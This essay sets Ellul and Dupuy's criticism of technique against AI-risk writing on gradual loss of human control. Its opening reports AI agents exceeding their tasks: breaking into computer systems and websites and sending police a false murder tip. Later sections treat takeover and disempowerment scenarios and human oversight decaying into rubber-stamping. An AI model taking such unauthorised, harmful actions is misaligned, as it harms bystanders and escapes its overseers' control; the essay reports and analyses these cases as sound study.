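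Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), adds that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic found these cases in a review it began in July and conceded that its training was not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

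This supports Bostrom and CAIS on one point that Heystee disputes. An identifiable system did things that its makers had not intended, and they could disconnect it. But the cases show only half of what Bostrom fears. The models used unintended means to pursue the tasks that people had given them, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they tried to keep the connection when the company cut it.

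Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls three earlier tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The testers had deliberately removed the models' safeguards against hacking, presumably to learn what they could do. Like Dupuy's engineer, they were looking for surprises. But they meant to find them inside a closed environment, and a configuration error had left it open to the internet. This was an ordinary accident, whereas Dupuy had said that the loss of control would not come about by error.

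One of the causes that Anthropic names is a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which closely resembles Ellul's description of technicians who adopt whatever works and treat a rule as an obstacle. A follower of Ellul will also notice that Anthropic's remedies (better training, monitoring and containment) are technical.

The suspension is harder to fit into Ellul's theory. The engineers themselves learned of a bad result and changed the conditions that had produced it, which is feedback in Ellul's strict sense. But they may not have given up much. The suspension covers tests inside the company, while the ability to use the web is a large part of what makes such agents worth buying. According to Сизов, OpenAI's agents have also broken into websites in search of information, including some that the Australian government runs, so a cautious company competes for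 the same customers with rivals that have the same problem. It will count against Ellul if Anthropic restores access because it has fixed the fault, and in his favour if it does so because it is falling behind.

### Who sets the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Ellul about how quickly people adopt an efficient method. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society changes. They reject technological determinism, which they define as the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They find this view among the heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI research as the main way to keep people safe.

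In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most American factories gained little from them until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. To do better, they had to give each machine its own motor, rearrange the building and retrain the staff. This forty-year delay counts against Ellul's claim that measurement automatically decides which technique is adopted.

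Kapoor and his colleagues give the current example of self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers but which many people resist. Another example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly, but doctors still have to test them on patients, which takes years.

Ellul could answer that a delay is not a change of direction, since the factories did go electric in the end. This reply works well for electricity but less well for medicine, because clinical trials do more than delay drugs. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market, so trials also determine which drugs people will take. Ellul would say that regulators judge by safety and effectiveness, which are technical standards, but legislators chose those standards. American law has required proof of safety since 1938, and Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had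 injured thousands of children, most of them in other countries.

Kapoor and his colleagues want the obstacles to change. They ask whether drug trials could be faster, perhaps with computer simulation, and they say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". In Ellul's terms, they propose to adapt society to the technique. They would reply that people can reform an institution to serve its purpose better, and that an equally reliable but faster trial would save lives. One can investigate whether a particular reform serves patients or merely suits the machines, but Ellul's theory assumes the latter.

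Slow institutions offer some protection against the process that Kulveit and his colleagues describe, since a ministry that takes ten years to adopt AI will still need its officials during that time. They offer much less protection against a system that acts whether or not anyone has adopted it. The Philadelphia police, for example, received a false tip from Claude without having to install it.

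## Why AI-risk writers rarely use this tradition

Kulveit and colleagues argue, much as Ellul did in 1954, that a society can slip out of human control without anyone intending it. Neither Ellul nor Dupuy is among their paper's roughly seventy references. They do draw on history and social theory, citing the historian Charles Tilly on the formation of states, Elizabeth Eisenstein on the printing press, and Marshall McLuhan, whom Winner had read alongside Ellul.

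AI-risk writers who take up Ellul's own question turn to a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who asked how much technological determinism can explain. Dafoe argues that economic and military competition limits what societies can do on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and then joined Google DeepMind. Readers who start with Dafoe may see no need for Ellul, since rivalry explains much of what Ellul attributed to technique itself.

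One reference list cannot represent the whole field. *Why do we need social singularity?* names Bostrom, Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who wrote the conventional accounts of AI catastrophe. A fuller count would have to include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the latest International AI Safety Report. Any of these might cite Ellul or Dupuy. Scholars of Ellul do write about AI. Heystee set Ellul against Bostrom, and Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, recommend Ellul's "too-often overlooked" theses as a guide to present technology.

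### A field that thought it was alone

In the Cambridge dissertation *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) found that neither history nor political theory played a prominent role in existential-risk research. The field draws on many other subjects, including computer science, law, economics, astrophysics, moral philosophy and synthetic biology. Hecker thinks the field's practical purpose partly explains the gap. Its researchers want to reduce the danger and persuade governments and companies, whereas historians and political theorists mostly offer reflection.

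As a result, Hecker says, these researchers believed they were virtually alone. In 2009 Bostrom counted "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risks. Hecker replies that the field looks new only by its own practical standards, because philosophers have discussed technology, human agency and human value for centuries. The neglect was mutual, since Hecker found no discussion of existential-risk theory in political science apart from two passing references by scholars of international relations.

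Historians have since filled part of the gap. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces how people came to think of human extinction as possible, and Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) discusses Günther Anders and Hans Jonas.

Hecker himself chose Heidegger, Arendt and Anders. Kulveit's references include none of them, nor the American historian of technology Lewis Mumford. Mumford wrote in English, and none of the four shared Ellul's Calvinist background or had a follower as notorious as Ellul's follower Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs. Explanations that apply only to Ellul, or only to France, therefore cannot account for all these omissions.

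### Ellul's American readers

The language barrier is a weak explanation for the neglect of Ellul. His three main books on technique have been available in English since 1990, and scholars still introduce him to English-speaking readers. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), for example, introduces his sociology.

Ellul was better received in the United States than in France. Carl Mitcham compares the two receptions in his chapter of *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century*, a collection of papers from a 2011 conference in Lisbon that he edited with Jerónimo and Garcia. The 1954 French edition of *The Technological Society* "made scarcely a ripple". It received ten reviews, mostly in Protestant periodicals, and only one appeared outside France. Ten years later the prestigious publisher Knopf released the American edition, with a foreword by the sociologist Robert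 Merton. It soon went into paperback and was still in print almost fifty years later.

Mitcham attributes this success to a chance affinity between Ellul's analysis and the experience of two groups of Americans. Christian social critics had taken part in the civil rights movement and seen racism in their own churches. Other readers had stopped believing in American exceptionalism, especially during the Vietnam War. Mitcham also thinks the new environmental movement helped, because Ellul described technology as replacing a natural environment with a technical one. Americans therefore read him as more of a defender of nature than his books justify.

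American specialists had met Ellul's ideas even earlier. According to The New Atlantis (2015), he sent a long essay to a conference on technology, whose papers appeared in 1962. Their editor wanted to put technology under "the control of reason". Ellul doubted that anyone could still do so, and his essay became a subject of dispute.

Language was more of a barrier with Dupuy. His main book on catastrophe came out in English only in 2023, twenty-one years after the French edition and nine years after *Superintelligence*. But he and Grinbaum had published its central ideas in English almost two decades earlier, so an interested reader could have found them.

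### Newcomb's problem again

Few of the people who welcomed Ellul in America were the kind who later wrote about AI risk. The programmers and analytic philosophers who did write about it like defined terms and separate premises, while Ellul writes in sweeping claims and hundreds of examples. Even George Ritzer, a sympathetic sociologist, complains in the Lisbon collection that Ellul should have distinguished harmful techniques from less harmful ones.

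Dupuy should have been much easier for AI-risk writers. He trained in mathematics and logic, and worked for years on Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the same puzzle and published a theory of rational choice in 2017. In one of their examples, a man is dying in a desert, and a driver who is extremely good at detecting lies offers to take him to the city if he will pay her a thousand dollars on arrival. Paying will gain him nothing once he is there, so a man who reasons only about the effects of his actions will refuse. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves him behind. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is rational to pay.

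Mary's reason for cooperating in Dupuy's game is almost the same. Peter would have foreseen any cheating and never given her a turn. Dupuy explains this by a special kind of time, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that the driver's prediction and the man's later choice both depend on how the man reasons. The two sides could have argued precisely about which explanation is better, so different training cannot fully explain the distance between them. Dupuy's metaphysics may have put some readers off. The Foresight Institute's reviewer, for example, liked his advice but skipped the passages on time.

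### Nothing to put in a model

A researcher can analyse Bostrom's paperclip machine as an agent with a goal and ask what it would do if someone tried to switch it off. Ellul's technique has no goal, and nobody can test it in a laboratory.

AI-risk writers also like to state probabilities. Kulveit and colleagues quote the American researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years 2030 to 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Ellul never offered such figures, and Dupuy thinks it a mistake to calculate the probability of a great catastrophe. In the Lisbon collection, José Luís Garcia and Helena Jerónimo argue much the same about the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. They object to calling such events "risks", because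 the word leaves out whatever a formula cannot capture.

This difference probably mattered in the early years of AI-risk research, when most arguments concerned a single powerful machine, but it matters less now. In 2019 Paul Christiano, another American researcher, described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", at the expense of things they cannot measure. Kulveit and colleagues state that people could lose control without any deliberate action by an AI system, and their argument does not depend on a probability. Critch's figures express his personal judgement. A follower of Ellul could attach a number to a forecast in the same way, and the number would be equally hard to check.

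By the time AI-risk writers became interested in whole societies, they had developed their own version of Ellul's problem, with its own vocabulary. They were more familiar with Christiano and Dafoe than with Ellul, a French professor of Roman law.

### Correct but powerless

Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar, thinks the criticism of technology is right but has failed. In an essay reprinted in Ellul Forum (2021), he describes a "Standard Critique of Technology", which he finds in Ivan Illich, the physicist Ursula Franklin, the philosopher Albert Borgmann and others, with Ellul and McLuhan as forerunners. According to this critique, powerful technologies come to dominate the people they should serve. People cannot live without tools, so they should choose those that support a good life. Jacobs's examples include a table where a family gathers and a musical instrument someone has learned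 to play well.

Jacobs calls this critique "cogent and correct" but says it has not even slowed the technologies the critics condemn. The critics wrote mainly books, which few people read. Most people also prefer whatever saves them effort and keeps them in step with their friends, and the critics have no answer to this preference.

The second reason is better than the first. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) was also a book, and Mitcham credits it with reviving the movement that led to a national environmental law in 1969 and the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. But Carson wrote about particular pesticides, which officials could restrict. Advice about choosing better tools gives officials much less to do. It also does little to protect people from runaway AI, since a family that gathers round the table every evening is no safer from a system that somebody else runs.

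Jacobs looks for an answer in Daoism, drawing on the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui. Hui retells an ancient story in which a duke learns how to live from a butcher whose knife stays sharp because he knows exactly where to cut. The story may change how a reader works, but it is hard to see how a regulator could use it.

People who want governments to act have a further reason to avoid Ellul. A guide to technological determinism from Aberystwyth University reports that one critic called his idea of autonomous technology "mystification". It also warns that the idea can disempower people politically. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained in 1976 that even the most senior managers presented themselves as innocent victims of a technology for which they accepted no responsibility. Campaigners who want to hold AI companies to account will not want to give the companies' directors this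 excuse.

Ellul hoped that people would resist once they understood their situation, so using him to excuse inaction misrepresents him. Yet he left so few means of resistance that practical people understandably looked elsewhere. They have not achieved a pause in AI research either, but they can at least tell a legislator which systems to test and what a company should report.

### Ellul's religion

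Most leading AI-risk writers are secular, and Ellul was a lay theologian. In the Lisbon collection, Jennifer Alexander finds a theological foundation in the criticism of technological society that Ellul presented to the World Council of Churches in Amsterdam in 1948. Virginia Landgraf finds another in his claim that measurement settles which method people use. She thinks he treated numerical answers as indisputable because of his beliefs about humanity after the Fall, not because of anything in mathematics.

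*In and Out of Control* instead reads *The Technological Society* as a naturalistic account of how technique displaces other values, and contrasts it with Heidegger's more metaphysical one. The text supports this reading well, since a reader doesn't need to believe in God to check Ellul's claims that the Paris police kept files on innocent people or that better looms led to better spinning machines.

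Religion affected who read Ellul. It helped him find readers in America, where Christian critics were among his best, and French Protestants still turn to him. Ensemble's Protestant publication *Affronter le siècle présent* (2020) presents AI as exactly the excessive growth of technique that he had foreseen. Programmers were less likely to come across him in Christian writing, but this does not show that his faith put them off.

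### Kaczynski and Bill Joy

Kaczynski, an American mathematician, killed three people and injured twenty-three with bombs he posted or planted between 1978 and 1995. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his long manifesto against industrial society, after he offered to stop the attacks if a newspaper published it. He greatly admired Ellul's *The Technological Society*. The political theorist Sean Fleming, who studied his papers, concluded in 2022 that Kaczynski had taken most of his ideas from Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Ellul, who died the year before the manifesto appeared, had called on people to resist inwardly and in their daily lives, and in 1969 he had published a Christian argument against justifying violence.

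There is little evidence that AI-risk writers avoided Ellul because Ted Kaczynski, a murderer, had admired him, though that would be understandable. The argument about machines in Kaczynski's manifesto reached technologists quickly. Ray Kurzweil quoted it in a 1999 book, where Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it. Joy then quoted it in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

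In that passage, Kaczynski expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because machines make better ones. He doubts that machines will seize power or that people will hand it to them on purpose, but he expects that society will eventually be so complex that only machines can run it, and that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same process a quarter of a century later.

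Joy found it painful to take the passage seriously, since one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter. He still wrote that he saw "some merit in the reasoning". He proposed that people give up developing the most dangerous technologies, among them self-copying machines. He turned to the economist Jacques Attali for a French view of the future and did not mention Ellul.

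Kaczynski's argument thus entered the debate despite his crimes, which may even have made it better known. But Joy's readers encountered the argument as Kaczynski's, and few would have looked for the French book it drew on.

### Transhumanist beginnings

Some of the first people to study existential risk were transhumanists. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to bring the singularity closer, and soon turned to its dangers.

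This background affected the concept of existential risk. As Hecker notes, the usual definition covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a desirable future. In the 2002 article that introduced the term, Bostrom called one kind of existential disaster a "crunch", in which human beings survive but can never become posthuman. If everyone took Dupuy's advice and permanently refused to remake the human condition, Bostrom could have counted the result as a catastrophe.

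The two sides therefore start from opposed ideas of what people should hope for. But Bostrom did respond to some opponents of enhancement. In 2005 he replied to Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, two of the best-known in America, and a year later he and Ord discussed Michael Sandel. These critics took part in American bioethics debates, where Bostrom could hardly overlook them. So opposition to transhumanism does not adequately explain why AI-risk writers rarely discuss the French critics, and it explains less as people with no interest in becoming posthuman join the field.

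### French disbelief

Many of the French writers who now draw on Ellul have little to offer someone worried about superintelligence, because they think superintelligence is a fantasy. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) treats it as a "mythology" that runs from Kurzweil's books to the open letter of March 2023.

This helps explain why AI-risk writers ignore recent French essays, but not why they ignore the older books. Ellul's claims about society do not depend on whether machines can think, and Dupuy has included runaway technologies among the disasters that worry him. If AI-risk writers read Ellul only through his present followers, they may wrongly conclude that his work is irrelevant to people who expect powerful machines.

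France also has campaigners who take superintelligence seriously. Pause IA is the French branch of an international movement to halt the development of the most powerful systems. In September 2025, the Paris-based Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA joined an American research centre and another non-profit to launch an international call for "red lines", or limits that no AI system may cross. The call is a few paragraphs long and mentions no philosopher, so it doesn't show whether its organisers read Ellul or Dupuy. It shares the concerns of the international debate, such as engineered pandemics and the loss of human control.

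Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group that has long opposed nanotechnology, rejects this whole approach. Its *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* objects to the endless discussion of AI's "costs and benefits" and of how to regulate or adapt to it. The group thinks such talk gets people used to AI as an irreversible fact. The group has a point about campaigners who negotiate only over conditions, since they have already accepted the technology. But Pause IA asks for a halt, and it has to describe the dangers to explain why.

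### What the separation costs

By neglecting this tradition, AI-risk writers lose a useful habit of questioning remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other things, that the law should require human oversight of critical decisions. Ellul would ask whether this addresses the cause of the problem. An official who has to review hundreds of AI recommendations a day may soon approve them all without reading them. Winner's idea of reverse adaptation suggests that the official's department could then redefine "oversight" to mean whatever its staff have time to do. Investigators could look for both effects, for instance by planting bad recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

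Ellul's mistakes are useful too. He linked one plausible step to the next and concluded that feeding five billion people would require forced labour. Some forecasts about AI have the same form, and a reader who knows that Ellul's failed will ask which step is most likely to fail. Dupuy adds that people can accept a forecast and still not act on it, a problem that better forecasts alone cannot solve. Someone who accepts Critch's figures, which imply a 40 per cent chance that nobody will be alive after 2050, may still save for a retirement in the 2060s. AI-risk writers have put much more work into estimating the danger than into finding out why this happens.

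The French critics' greatest loss is a way to test their claims. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Ellul's followers could use such measures to find out where people are losing control, how fast, and whether anyone has ever regained it.

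French critics also give up influence over particular systems. Those who regard superintelligence as a myth have no reason to ask whether a company's tests for dangerous abilities work, so they leave that question to a research community whose supporters, as Hecker points out, include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other technology magnates.
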